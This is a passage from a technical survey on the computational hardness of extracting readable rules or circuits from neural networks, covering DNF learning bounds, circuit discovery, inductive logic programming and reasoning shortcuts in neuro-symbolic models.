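Multiplying this out gives the three-term DNF above, so the two formulas agree on all 16 inputs. For a large graph, a CNF that fits the examples is just as easy to write down, but converting it to a three-term DNF requires finding a colouring. A learner can therefore predict the function well and still be unable to write it as three terms.

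Finding the formula is easier with access to the network. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently recover a DNF with any fixed number of terms, and express it in that form, if it can make the same membership and equivalence queries as L*. Pitt and Valiant's hardness result applies to a learner that has only recorded examples.

### When prediction itself is hard

A learner that may return any program can efficiently predict DNFs with a fixed number of terms. When the number of terms grows as a power of n, the number of input bits, the fastest known method for arbitrary distributions takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, who published the method in 2001, proved that for each such DNF, some polynomial of degree roughly n^(1/3) in the input bits is positive exactly where the DNF outputs 1. Linear programming can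 then find coefficients that fit the examples. The learner returns this large polynomial, which is not readable as a list of rules. If the learner must return a DNF, the best time reported in Bshouty's *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (2023) is 2^Õ(√n).

Proving that no efficient predictor exists is harder, because the learner can return any program and reductions like Pitt and Valiant's depend on the form of the answer. Researchers instead assume that another well-studied problem is hard. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, use K-SAT, the problem of choosing n bits to satisfy a list of ORs with K conditions each. A long random list almost certainly has no solution, but proving this for a particular list seems difficult. In *On Learning vs. Refutation*, the assumption is that for every constant c there is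 some K such that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove, for most random lists of nᶜ ORs, that they have no solution.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz convert a K-SAT list into labelled examples. If the list has a solution, some small DNF fits the labels. If the list is random, any fixed classifier is very unlikely to fit them. An efficient learner reads few examples, so it can return only a limited number of different answers, and on a random list all of them are probably bad. Running the learner and checking its error would therefore distinguish solvable lists from random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do under the assumption. The result covers DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n. For the hardest of these, an efficient learner can do essentially no better than guess, because a standard technique called boosting could combine many slightly good predictors into one very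 good one.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) extends this to DNFs whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly. The proof assumes that some functions can stretch a short random string into a much longer one that efficient algorithms can't reliably tell from random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Daniely and Vardi also prove that ReLU networks are hard to learn from random examples, even with one hidden layer if the number of hidden units grows with n. With one more layer, prediction is hard even when the inputs come from a normal distribution.

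A function can be hard to predict even if it ignores almost all of its inputs. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, studies functions of N bits that depend on only about log N of them, where the learner isn't told which bits matter. Trying every set of relevant bits is too slow, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 bits from 1,000. Vardi assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. This is a problem about noisy linear equations, and much of modern cryptography depends on its hardness. In the proof, each example is an encrypted bit, written in a long form so that decryption reads only a few positions, and its label is the original bit. Anyone with the public key can generate such examples, so a learner that could predict the labels would break the encryption. The result also applies to DNFs of polynomial size. Whether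 it extends to uniformly random inputs is an open question.

In 1994 Jeffrey Jackson gave an efficient algorithm that learns to predict any polynomial-size DNF on uniformly random inputs, provided it can query the function on any input it chooses. Every such DNF agrees or disagrees with some parity (a test of whether an odd number of certain bits are on) noticeably more often than chance. The algorithm uses queries to find such a parity, gives more weight to the inputs it still predicts wrongly, and repeats. It returns a weighted vote of the parities it found. Someone with a copy of a network could run this algorithm, but would again get a good predictor and no readable rules.

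### Shrinking a known formula

A researcher with a correct but long formula already knows the function, so all that remains is to search for a shorter formula, and more evidence can't help with that. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that deciding whether a DNF has an equivalent one below a given size is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. A proposed solution to a typical NP problem is quick to check, but checking a shorter formula means showing that it agrees with the original on every input, which is itself a hard problem.

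A method that converts a network into a large exact formula leaves much of the work of finding the right formula undone. For example, Zhang and Bölcskei's method converts a ReLU network into a logical formula about as large as the network.

### Searching with the network in hand

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, analyse a task that is close to extraction. The searcher receives a circuit that computes a function, a program that generates typical inputs, and a promise that some decision tree with s leaves matches the function on those inputs. The searcher must then build a decision tree that nearly matches it. The researchers describe this as a model of turning a trained network into a decision tree.

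The fastest known method with a guarantee, published by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler in 1989, takes time n^O(log s). It guesses which bit the tree tests first and which branch has at most half of the leaves, builds that branch in the same way, and then builds the other. Koch and colleagues proved that any method needs time of roughly n^(log log s) when s = n and the permitted error is 1/n, but their proof relied on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. Even before the refutation, the gap between the lower bound and the known method's running time was large. With n = s = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the lower bound was about 10¹⁰ steps, while the known method needs about 10³⁰.

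The proof starts from set cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. Suppose set A contains p and q, set B contains q and r, and set C contains only r. We give each set a bit and write each element as an input in which the bits of the sets that contain it are 0 and the rest are 1. With the bits in the order A, B, C, p = 011, q = 001 and r = 100. The function outputs 0 on these three inputs and 1 on 111, and no other inputs occur. An AND of bits matches the function exactly when the corresponding sets together contain every element, so finding the shortest AND means finding the smallest cover.

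Koch and colleagues amplify small differences in cover size by replacing each bit with the XOR of several new bits. A DNF needs exponentially many terms to express XOR, so if the smallest cover is even moderately larger, every accurate DNF must be far larger. The lower bound therefore holds even if the answer may be any DNF instead of a decision tree. Bshouty proves the same bounds for formulas without negation by replacing XOR with a majority vote.

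The same problem arises in circuit discovery, where the researcher looks for a small part of a network that preserves its behaviour. We can build a network with one hidden unit for each set and one input for each element. A unit switches on when the input is an element of its set, and the network outputs 1 if any unit is on. If we keep some units and set the rest to zero, the output stays at 1 for every element exactly when the sets for the units we kept cover all the elements. Finding the smallest circuit for these inputs is therefore NP-hard, even though all the weights are known and there is only one hidden layer.

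Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham systematically studied the problems of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They found that many versions are intractable, and that many remain so even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some more modest goals are achievable. For example, a researcher can efficiently find a circuit with at least one indispensable unit by removing units one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back.

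Checking a finished description can also be hard. Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A false rule therefore has a short disproof, an input that breaks it, but no one knows whether every true rule has a short proof. Wurm turns a 3-SAT problem into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the problem has a solution. Checking the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" is then as hard as showing that no solution exists. Testing the rule on random inputs gives a good estimate of how often it fails, but can easily miss a rare exception.

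### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, is the claim that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. The randomised form extends the claim to algorithms that use random choices. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that take time 2^O(n log log n / √log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so both forms are false.

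| Result | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitt and Valiant on three-term DNFs | NP ≠ RP | none |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz on prediction | random K-SAT is hard to refute | none |
| Daniely and Vardi on prediction | local pseudorandom generators exist | none |
| Vardi on prediction | LWE is hard | none |
| Koch and colleagues on extraction | randomised ETH | the lower bound loses its support |

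The random K-SAT assumption resembles the exponential time hypothesis but concerns polynomial-time algorithms. The new algorithms are far slower than that, so they don't contradict it. Koch and colleagues' bound is now unproved but could still be true, because a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

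The obvious replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim. The paper also shows that many bounds based on ETH hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents, but that the hypothesis is too weak to establish logarithmic factors in an exponent.

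Koch and colleagues' extraction bound seems to depend on such a factor. The usual way to turn 3-SAT into set cover splits the n variables into k groups and makes a set for each of the 2^(n/k) ways to assign values to a group's variables. Choosing k sets that cover everything then solves the 3-SAT problem. If there are N sets, a set cover algorithm with running time Nᵗ solves 3-SAT in time of about 2^(tn/k), so under ETH, t must grow in proportion to k. But the proof works only if k is at most about log n, and in that range the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows t to be constant, which would make the set cover algorithm efficient.

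An efficient algorithm would still be a surprise. With k close to log n, it would solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^(n log log n / log n), faster than the October algorithms. Brunner and colleagues describe a 2026 note, *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?*, in which Xiaoyu Li proposes hypotheses that can distinguish between such running times. They rule out randomised algorithms that solve formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)ᶜ). The new algorithms refute them for c below ½, but larger values remain open. By the calculation above, a hypothesis of this kind with c between ½ and 1 would be enough to rule out an efficient extraction method, though with a weaker bound than the original.

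Another candidate assumption is FPT ≠ W[1], which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses instead of ETH to derive bounds. Roughly, it is the assumption that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a graph in time bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size times a factor that depends only on k. Karthik, Laekhanukar and Manurangsi showed in 2018 that under this assumption small set covers are hard even to approximate. Using their theorem in Koch and colleagues' proof appears to rule out efficient extraction again, if the assumption also holds for randomised algorithms.

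Koch and colleagues also proved, assuming randomised ETH, that it takes time exponential in some power of d to distinguish functions that match a tree of depth d from functions far from every such tree. This bound should also hold under the randomised Satisfiability Hypothesis, because it doesn't specify the power. So a researcher whose search for a small tree fails may have no quick way to learn whether one exists. In a 2023 follow-up, Koch, Strassle and Tan proved, without assuming ETH, that learning the smallest decision tree is NP-hard even with queries.

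### Hardness and uniqueness

Most of these theorems assume that a short description exists, and the difficulty is in finding it. Whether the description is hard to find is a separate question from whether it is unique. Suppose a graph has only one three-colouring, apart from swapping the colours, and uses each colour at least twice. Then exactly one three-term DNF fits the graph's examples, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it in general. In the set cover example, the search is trivial but the answer is not unique. Both "a AND b" and "a AND c" match the function on every input that occurs, but they disagree on 110, which never occurs. The corresponding network also has two smallest circuits, one with the units for A and B and one with the units for A and C.

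The difficulty of the search makes it harder to tell whether a description is unique. If two searches return different circuits, the circuits may be equally good, or one search may have stopped too early. Even if both searches return the same circuit, it may not be the only one, because the searches may share a bias. To show that a circuit is unique, a researcher has to rule out every other candidate, and checking them all is feasible only in tiny networks.

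Even unlimited computing power wouldn't always let us single out one function. Wurm proves that a finite set of ordinary if-then rules can determine the exact function of a ReLU network with real inputs and outputs only if that function is constant. Each rule only restricts the output to some range over some region of inputs. If the output changes anywhere, we can alter the network's function slightly in a small region without breaking a rule. The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, so it doesn't prevent rules from fixing a yes-or-no answer on a finite set of bits.

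### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem shows that no efficient method works for every function in some class. The hard functions in Vardi's proof are decryption functions with random secret keys, and there is little reason to expect an ordinary trained network to compute one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an efficient learning algorithm when it runs for a practical amount of time, so if the theorems' assumptions hold, it can't learn these functions from random examples either. Anyone who has the training data, the code and the random seed can also repeat the training and get a program that predicts the network's outputs perfectly.

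That argument has exceptions, since someone could set a network's weights by hand or design its training data around a secret. It also covers only prediction. A network can be easy to copy but hard to describe with a short formula, and repeating the training produces another network with the same unlabeled weights. Training could plausibly produce the set cover network above, because its weights are so simple, but finding its smallest circuit is hard only if the sets overlap in complicated ways. If a trained network's units overlap less, or if a few of them account for most of its output, a simple search that adds the most useful unit at each step may find a circuit close to the smallest.

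## Logic programs and the meaning of their symbols

The rules of a logic program contain variables and describe relations between objects. One such rule is "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y", which works for any number of people. A Boolean formula can't express this rule because it refers to a fixed list of input bits. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the task of learning a logic program from examples.

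In a small example from Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, the learner has to work out how to find the last letter of a word. It sees that "inductive" gives e, "logic" gives c and "programming" gives g. It also knows three relations: the head of a list is its first letter, the tail is everything after that, and a list can be empty. One solution is:

- last(A, B) ← tail(A, C), empty(C), head(A, B)
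- last(A, B) ← tail(A, C), last(C, B)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". So B is the last letter of A if B is the only letter in A, or if B is the last letter of A's tail. The rule with "last" on both sides is recursive. Without recursion, the learner would need a separate rule for each word length.

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, define an inductive logic programming (ILP) problem by three sets of facts, which are background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. A program entails a fact if we can derive the fact by applying its rules repeatedly, starting from the background knowledge. A solution is a program that entails every positive example and no negative one.

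A learner also needs a restricted rule language. Otherwise it could return the positive examples as its program, which would fit perfectly but give no answer for any new word. Evans and Grefenstette forbid rules that mention particular objects, and they require every rule to have exactly two conditions (a single condition is written twice). Such restrictions prevent memorising, but several programs can still fit the examples.

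### Two programs for the even numbers

Evans and Grefenstette gave their system the numbers from 0 to 10, with the background facts zero(0), succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and so on, where succ(X, Y) means Y comes right after X. The positive examples were the even numbers and the negative examples were the odd ones. With different settings, the system found two programs.

The step-two program:

- even(X) ← zero(X)
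- even(X) ← even(Y), step2(Y, X)
- step2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)

The odd program:

- even(X) ← zero(X)
- even(X) ← odd(Y), succ(Y, X)
- odd(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y, X)

Both step2 and odd are invented predicates, which a learner introduces to help define the relation it is learning. Neither appears in the background knowledge or the examples. The system gave them neutral names such as "pred1", and the meaningful names here are a reader's interpretation.

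Both programs have three rules and five conditions, and they agree on every number, so they tie just as the two minimal DNFs for the not-all-equal function did. But they derive different intermediate facts:

| Round | New facts, step-two program | New facts, odd program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | even(0) and all the step2 facts | even(0) |
| 2 | even(2) | odd(1) |
| 3 | even(4) | even(2) |
| 4 | even(6) | odd(3) |

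The step-two program reaches even(10) in round 6, and the odd program reaches it in round 11. Replacing each invented predicate with its definition removes this difference, because both programs then have the same recursive rule, even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y, Z), succ(Z, X). So the original programs differ only in which intermediate result has a name.

That disagreement matters to anyone who wants to describe a network. Suppose a recurrent network reads a number as a row of tally marks and flips one unit at each mark. That unit holds the value of "odd", and nothing in the network corresponds to step2. Only evidence from inside the network could show this.

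Inventing predicates is also difficult in practice. Cropper and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many arguments an invented predicate should have, or in what order, and most systems that can invent predicates need a lot of guidance from the user. They also describe Knorf, a program that rewrites logic programs by changing their invented predicates and can remove half or more of their conditions. The text of a program can therefore change a lot while the program still does the same job.

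### What the identifiability theorems fix

Several theorems establish when a learner is certain to find the right program. Some guarantee the program's text, meaning its rules up to the names of variables, while others guarantee only its consequences, meaning the facts it entails.

E. Mark Gold introduced the standard model in 1967. A learner sees an endless list of examples, in which every fact eventually appears, and makes a guess after each one. It identifies the target in the limit if its guesses eventually settle permanently on a correct description. If the examples include false facts labelled as false, the learner can always guess the first program on its list that fits the examples so far. This method works for any class of programs that the learner can list and check against the data, because every wrong program ahead of the right one eventually meets a counterexample. The learner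 cannot determine whether it has settled, and the order of its list determines which program text it settles on. A learner that lists the step-two program before the odd program will never guess the odd program.

Gold also proved that true facts alone are often not enough. Suppose the target might be any finite set of numbers, or the set of all even numbers. A learner that sees 0, 2, 4 and 6 and guesses "all even numbers" may be wrong forever, because the target may be just those four numbers and no later example would contradict the guess. A learner that never makes this guess fails if the target is all the even numbers.

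Takeshi Shinohara showed around 1990 that limiting the length of the program can solve this problem. For any fixed n, a learner can identify programs with at most n rules from true facts alone, as long as no condition in a rule is ever longer than the rule's conclusion. With this limit, the learner doesn't have to consider a separate rule for every example. The limit doesn't determine the program's exact text, because two programs within it can have the same consequences.

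Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System, from the early 1980s, replaces Gold's list with a more directed search. When the current program derives a false fact, the system goes back through the derivation, asking a teacher whether each intermediate fact is true, until it finds a rule with true conditions and a false conclusion. It then deletes that rule. When the program fails to derive a true fact, the system adds more specific versions of rules it deleted earlier. Shapiro proved that this identifies a correct program in the limit if the rule language contains one and its derivations are not too long. The teacher must answer questions about every predicate, including the intermediate ones, so a teacher who can answer questions about "odd" but has no concept of step2 has already chosen between the two programs.

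Gordon Plotkin's results from around 1970 do fix text, but only for one rule at a time. In the rule

grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y), parent(X, W),

the last condition is redundant, because we can always choose W to be Z. Plotkin called a rule reduced if it has no redundant conditions of this kind. He proved that rules that are equivalent in this sense all have the same reduced form, apart from the names of their variables. Every rule in the step-two and odd programs is already reduced, so the theorem can't choose between them.

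Katsumi Inoue, Tony Ribeiro and colleagues study systems that change in steps, such as genes that switch each other on and off. Their method learns rules from pairs of states, one before a step and one after it. Given the next state for every possible state, it returns every prime rule (a prime implicant written as a rule), and this set is unique. But n genes have 2ⁿ possible states, so this requires 2ⁿ transitions, or about a million for 20 genes.

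| Result | Evidence | What it fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | every fact, labelled true or false | consequences |
| Shinohara | every true fact, plus a limit on the number of rules | consequences |
| Shapiro | every fact, plus a teacher's answers about all predicates | consequences, including those for intermediate predicates |
| Plotkin | one rule that is already known | text |
| Inoue and Ribeiro | the next state for every state | text, by keeping all prime rules |

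### Differentiable ILP

Traditional ILP systems search through programs one by one, and a single mislabelled example can make them reject the right program. Evans and Grefenstette instead built differentiable ILP (∂ILP), a network whose weights represent choices between rules, so that gradient descent can do the search.

The user supplies a template for each rule. The template sets how many extra variables the rule can have and whether its conditions can include the target predicate or an invented one. The system writes out every rule that matches the templates. Two rules define each predicate, so the system keeps one weight for every possible pair of rules and converts these weights into probabilities.

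Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1, which starts at 1 for background facts and 0 for the rest. In each round of inference, the system applies every pair of rules and averages the results in proportion to each pair's probability. It multiplies the values of conditions joined by AND. If a fact had the value x and the rules now give it y, its new value is x + y − xy. After a fixed number of rounds, the system compares the values of the examples with their labels and adjusts the weights. It still performs reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels are wrong.

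On tasks without errors, a successful run puts all the probability on one pair of rules for each predicate, so the program can be read off without losing any information. If the probability stays spread over several pairs, Evans and Grefenstette keep every rule with a probability above 0.1. The resulting program may then behave differently from the network.

The templates largely determine which program the system finds. The template for the step-two program requires an invented predicate with two arguments, whose rule can use only zero and succ. The odd program doesn't fit this template, because "odd" has one argument and its definition uses "even". To get the odd program, the researchers supplied an invented predicate with one argument, which can't express a relation between two numbers. They had therefore chosen between the programs before training began.

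Other ILP systems need even more specific hints. To learn the step-two program, Metagol needs a pattern containing the exact form of the recursive rule. Evans and Grefenstette consider the need for templates the main weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They also tried listing templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and running them in batches on a large cluster. This works without a hand-made template, but it takes a huge amount of computation, and the order of the list can influence which program is found first.

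Even a fixed template can leave ties. In one of their examples, the system has to learn when a path leads from X to Y, given the direct links between points. The templates allow 8 candidates for one rule and 58 for the other, or 464 pairs. If one rule is path(X, Y) ← link(X, Y), at least three of the 58 candidates complete a correct program:

- path(X, Y) ← link(X, Z), path(Z, Y)
- path(X, Y) ← path(X, Z), link(Z, Y)
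- path(X, Y) ← path(X, Z), path(Z, Y)

One logic program extends a path at the start, another extends it at the end, and a third joins two paths. All three give the right answer for every set of links, as long as the system runs enough rounds of inference. The random starting weights can affect which program training finds.

Training can also miss a correct program. Evans and Grefenstette's system learned divisibility by 5 in only 30% of its random initializations. They recommend running it many times and keeping the result that fits the training data best.

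Newer systems do without rule templates. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) starts from a list of m possible conditions and trains the network to require each one, require its negation or leave it out, which gives 3ᵐ possible versions of each rule. This is much more flexible than a short list of templates, but someone still has to supply the possible conditions and decide how many rules to allow.

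### Rules for genes and games

The gene networks that Inoue and Ribeiro studied are a good test of whether a neural network can recover true rules, because researchers know the rules that generated the data. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks with one layer of ANDs followed by one layer of ORs. Each weight in the AND layer lies between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means that the rule requires the input to be on, −1 means that the rule requires it to be off, and 0 means that the input doesn't matter. After training, an algorithm rounds the weights one at a time to whole numbers and removes any that don't help.

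On four Boolean networks, this method predicted more than 97% of values correctly with 16% of the data. With 40% of the data, its predictions were perfect, and Perreault and colleagues report that it identified the true rules. The errors with less data mean that some of those programs produce different outputs from the true ones. Even perfect prediction does not establish that the rules match, because a program can contain a redundant rule, or split "a" into "a AND b" and "a AND NOT b", without changing any output.

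Experiments with tic-tac-toe show how programs with different rules can each predict perfectly. The network's input is the board at the end of a game, and its output is whether X has won. The obvious program has eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal. The method recovered exactly these in the main experiment. In an earlier test, it found the rules for the rows and columns, but it found "O has no square on this diagonal" instead of "X has all three squares on this diagonal".

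That rule is correct for every finished game. Every row, column and diagonal shares a square with each of the two diagonals, so if O has no square on one of them, O hasn't won. Since the game is finished, either X has won or the board is full. If the board is full, X has the whole diagonal and has therefore won. The two programs disagree on unfinished games such as the empty board, where the alternative rule gives X a win.

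Perreault and colleagues also compared their method with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a similar network that takes a weighted sum of its rules at the end. The second dataset in the table is an artificial puzzle with 15 true rules. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a method finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Dataset | Method | F1 score | True rules recovered | Extra rules, relative to the number of true ones |
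| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe | Neural Logic Network | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | RRL | 100% | 75% | 3,820% |
| Monk's second problem | Neural Logic Network | 79% | 53% | 24% |
| Monk's second problem | RRL | 95% | 0% | 573% |

On Monk's second problem, the method that predicts much better recovers none of the true rules, so prediction scores are a poor guide to whether a method has recovered the right program.

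Even when a logical rule is correct, the network doesn't determine how to interpret it. Perreault and colleagues note that an AND of several conditions might describe the causes that together produce an effect, or the effects that together reveal a cause.

### Right rules, wrong concepts

In all these examples, the basic symbols have a fixed meaning. The input succ(2, 3) is a fact about 2 and 3, whatever the learner does with it. This changes when a neural network has to compute the symbols from an image. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network called the concept extractor turns the input into concepts such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and logical rules then turn the concepts into an output. The training data usually include labels for the correct outputs but not for the concepts.

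*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car can learn to stop correctly every time while its "red light" concept also switches on for pedestrians. If its "pedestrian" concept stays off, nothing in the training data will reveal the mistake. If someone then adds an emergency rule that lets the car proceed past a red light when there are no pedestrians, the car may drive into a pedestrian. Solving a task with wrongly assigned concepts is called a reasoning shortcut.

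Parity gives a case small enough to check in full. Two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the two digits. The concept extractor turns the images into two bits, and a fixed rule computes their XOR. Suppose that the extractor reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| Digits | Inverted concepts | XOR of digits | XOR of inverted concepts | Sum of digits | Sum of inverted concepts |
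| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every XOR label right, so no amount of XOR-labelled data can reveal the inversion. Labels for the sum can reveal it, because two 0s should give 0 but the inverted concepts give 2.

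Sum labels are not quite enough if a single network reads both images together, because it could read (0, 1) as (1, 0) and still get the right sum. We can rule this out by using the same extractor on each image separately. The extractor then has only four options: copy the digit, invert it, always output 0, or always output 1. Only copying gives the right sums. With XOR labels, copying and inverting both give the right answers.

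Interventions on the concepts would not reveal the inversion either. If we set one of the concept bits by hand, the output changes exactly as the XOR rule predicts, because the network applies that rule. "This network computes the XOR of two bits" accurately describes everything after the extractor. The mistake is in what the bits stand for, and to find it we have to compare them with the images.

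### When concepts are identifiable

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count how many ways of assigning concepts fit a task whose rules are fixed in advance. They assume that the input determines the true concepts, the labels contain no errors, the training data include every combination of concepts, and the extractor can learn any mapping.

Suppose that n_y combinations of concepts lead to the label y. The extractor can send each of these to any of the n_y combinations without changing the label, which gives n_y^(n_y) possibilities. Multiplying over all labels gives the total:

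number of fitting assignments = ∏ n_y^(n_y).

For the XOR of two digits, two combinations produce each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 assignments fit the labels. Any extractor that outputs probabilities and fits the labels perfectly is a mixture of these assignments. Labels alone therefore identify the concepts only if every label comes from exactly one combination, which is rare in practice.

Marconato and colleagues then ask how far two remedies reduce the number. Reconstruction trains another network to rebuild the input from the concepts, so that different combinations must stay different. Concept supervision gives the correct concepts for some inputs. For the parity of three bits, where each label has four combinations, their formulas give:

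| Training signal | Fitting assignments |
| --- | --- |
| labels only | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| labels and reconstruction | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| labels and concepts for 4 of the 8 combinations, two per label | 4² × 4² = 256 |
| labels, reconstruction and the same 4 combinations | 2! × 2! = 4 |
| labels, reconstruction and 6 of the 8 combinations, three per label | 1 |

Restricting the extractor can achieve more than either remedy. If the same extractor is applied to each of the three bits separately, only the correct assignment fits, because inverting all three bits changes their parity. Inverting two bits leaves their parity unchanged, so with two bits the inverted assignment also fits. The restriction also requires the concepts to be of the same kind and to appear in separate, known parts of the input, so it doesn't work for pedestrians and red lights, which appear in the same picture and look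 nothing alike.

The problem grows when the network has to learn the rules as well as the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, again assuming that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. Nobody has named the learned concepts in advance, so a looser standard makes sense. They count as correct if they match the true concepts after being reordered and having their values relabelled, provided that the learned rules undo these changes. By this standard, inverting both bits in the XOR task is a harmless renaming, although it was an error when the rules were fixed and the concepts named.

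Their theorem counts the combinations of concept assignment and rule that fit all the training labels, then subtracts those that are correct by this standard. Each remaining combination is a joint reasoning shortcut. If an unrestricted extractor and an unrestricted rule have to learn XOR from all four pairs of digits, 168 combinations fit but only 8 are correct, which leaves 160 shortcuts. If the same extractor reads each image separately, two combinations fit and both are correct, so there are no shortcuts.

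These counts cover only deterministic assignments and rules. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if no deterministic shortcut exists and the learned rules meet a further condition, then no shortcut that mixes several possibilities exists either, and the concepts and rules are identifiable. The condition is roughly that the rules become less confident when the extractor is undecided between concepts with different labels.

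Gaps in the training data can reintroduce shortcuts. If (0, 1) never appears, two shortcuts remain even with the shared extractor. In these, the concepts are either correct or inverted, but the rule gives the wrong answer for the missing pair. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a version with the digits from 0 to 9, where the label is whether the sum is odd and the training data contain no pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit these data by reducing each digit to its parity and subtracting the second parity from the first. This is simpler than learning to recognize ten digits and add them, but it gives the wrong answer for every missing pair.

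### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues trained a network on the three-bit parity task to see whether shortcuts occur in practice. Without concept supervision, the network learned shortcuts with and without reconstruction. Concept supervision helps, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of concept values, which is about a million for 20 yes-or-no concepts. Annotators would have to label far fewer examples if the extractor had to treat each concept separately, and Marconato and colleagues expect such restrictions to be part of any good solution.

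Labels for an additional task, such as the sum of the digits, can also help when the new labels distinguish combinations that the old ones don't. The 2026 overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists this and many other remedies, including changes to the rules and comparison with a few typical examples of each concept. It concludes that finding an effective remedy that doesn't need extensive annotation is an open problem.

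The results are worse when the network also learns the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues tested several remedies that work for fixed rules and found that their benefits mostly didn't carry over. Even combined, the remedies often failed to produce the right concepts and rules. This case is the closest to explaining an ordinary trained network, where nobody has supplied the rules or the concepts. Researchers who learn features from a network's activations without labels also have to work out afterwards what those features mean.

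A researcher can measure how uncertain the concepts are instead of trying to identify them. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) treat shortcuts as symmetries of the rules, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every label the same. They average the extractor's output over all these changes. In the XOR task, if the extractor is certain of (0, 1), averaging gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 50% each. The label stays certain, since both pairs have an XOR of 1, but confidence in each concept's value drops to 50%, which is the most the labels can justify.

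On image tasks with known shortcuts, this gave more accurate confidence levels than training a varied group of networks and combining their answers, without reducing label accuracy. The averaging is exact only if the changes are also symmetries of the data. If 0s were much more common than 1s, for example, the two readings would no longer be equally likely.

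## Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for a computer to check every circuit. Their counts, published in February 2025, therefore don't depend on a search method that might have missed some circuits.

### Starting with the place or the algorithm

Researchers can look for the algorithm a network runs in two ways. In a "where-then-what" study, they look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then work out what each part computes. In a "what-then-where" study, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for the activations that hold its intermediate values.

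We can try both by hand on the sum network, where h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. It has six connections, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to keep some and set the rest to zero. To test a circuit, we run it on all four inputs and compare its outputs with the full network's. Only the complete network passes. If h₂ loses either input, it is always zero and the output is wrong on (1, 1). If h₁ loses either input, the output is wrong on (1, 0) or (0, 1).

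To interpret this circuit, we turn each activation into a bit and look for a logic gate that fits. The unit h₁ is on when a OR b holds, and h₂ is on when a AND b holds. On ordinary inputs h₂ is never on while h₁ is off, so the output gate could be either "h₁ AND NOT h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂". Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for either unit gives four versions of each reading, or eight in total, but only two differ in more than their labels. To decide between those two, we intervene by setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1. The output is −2, which counts as 0, so "h₁ AND NOT h₂" is right.

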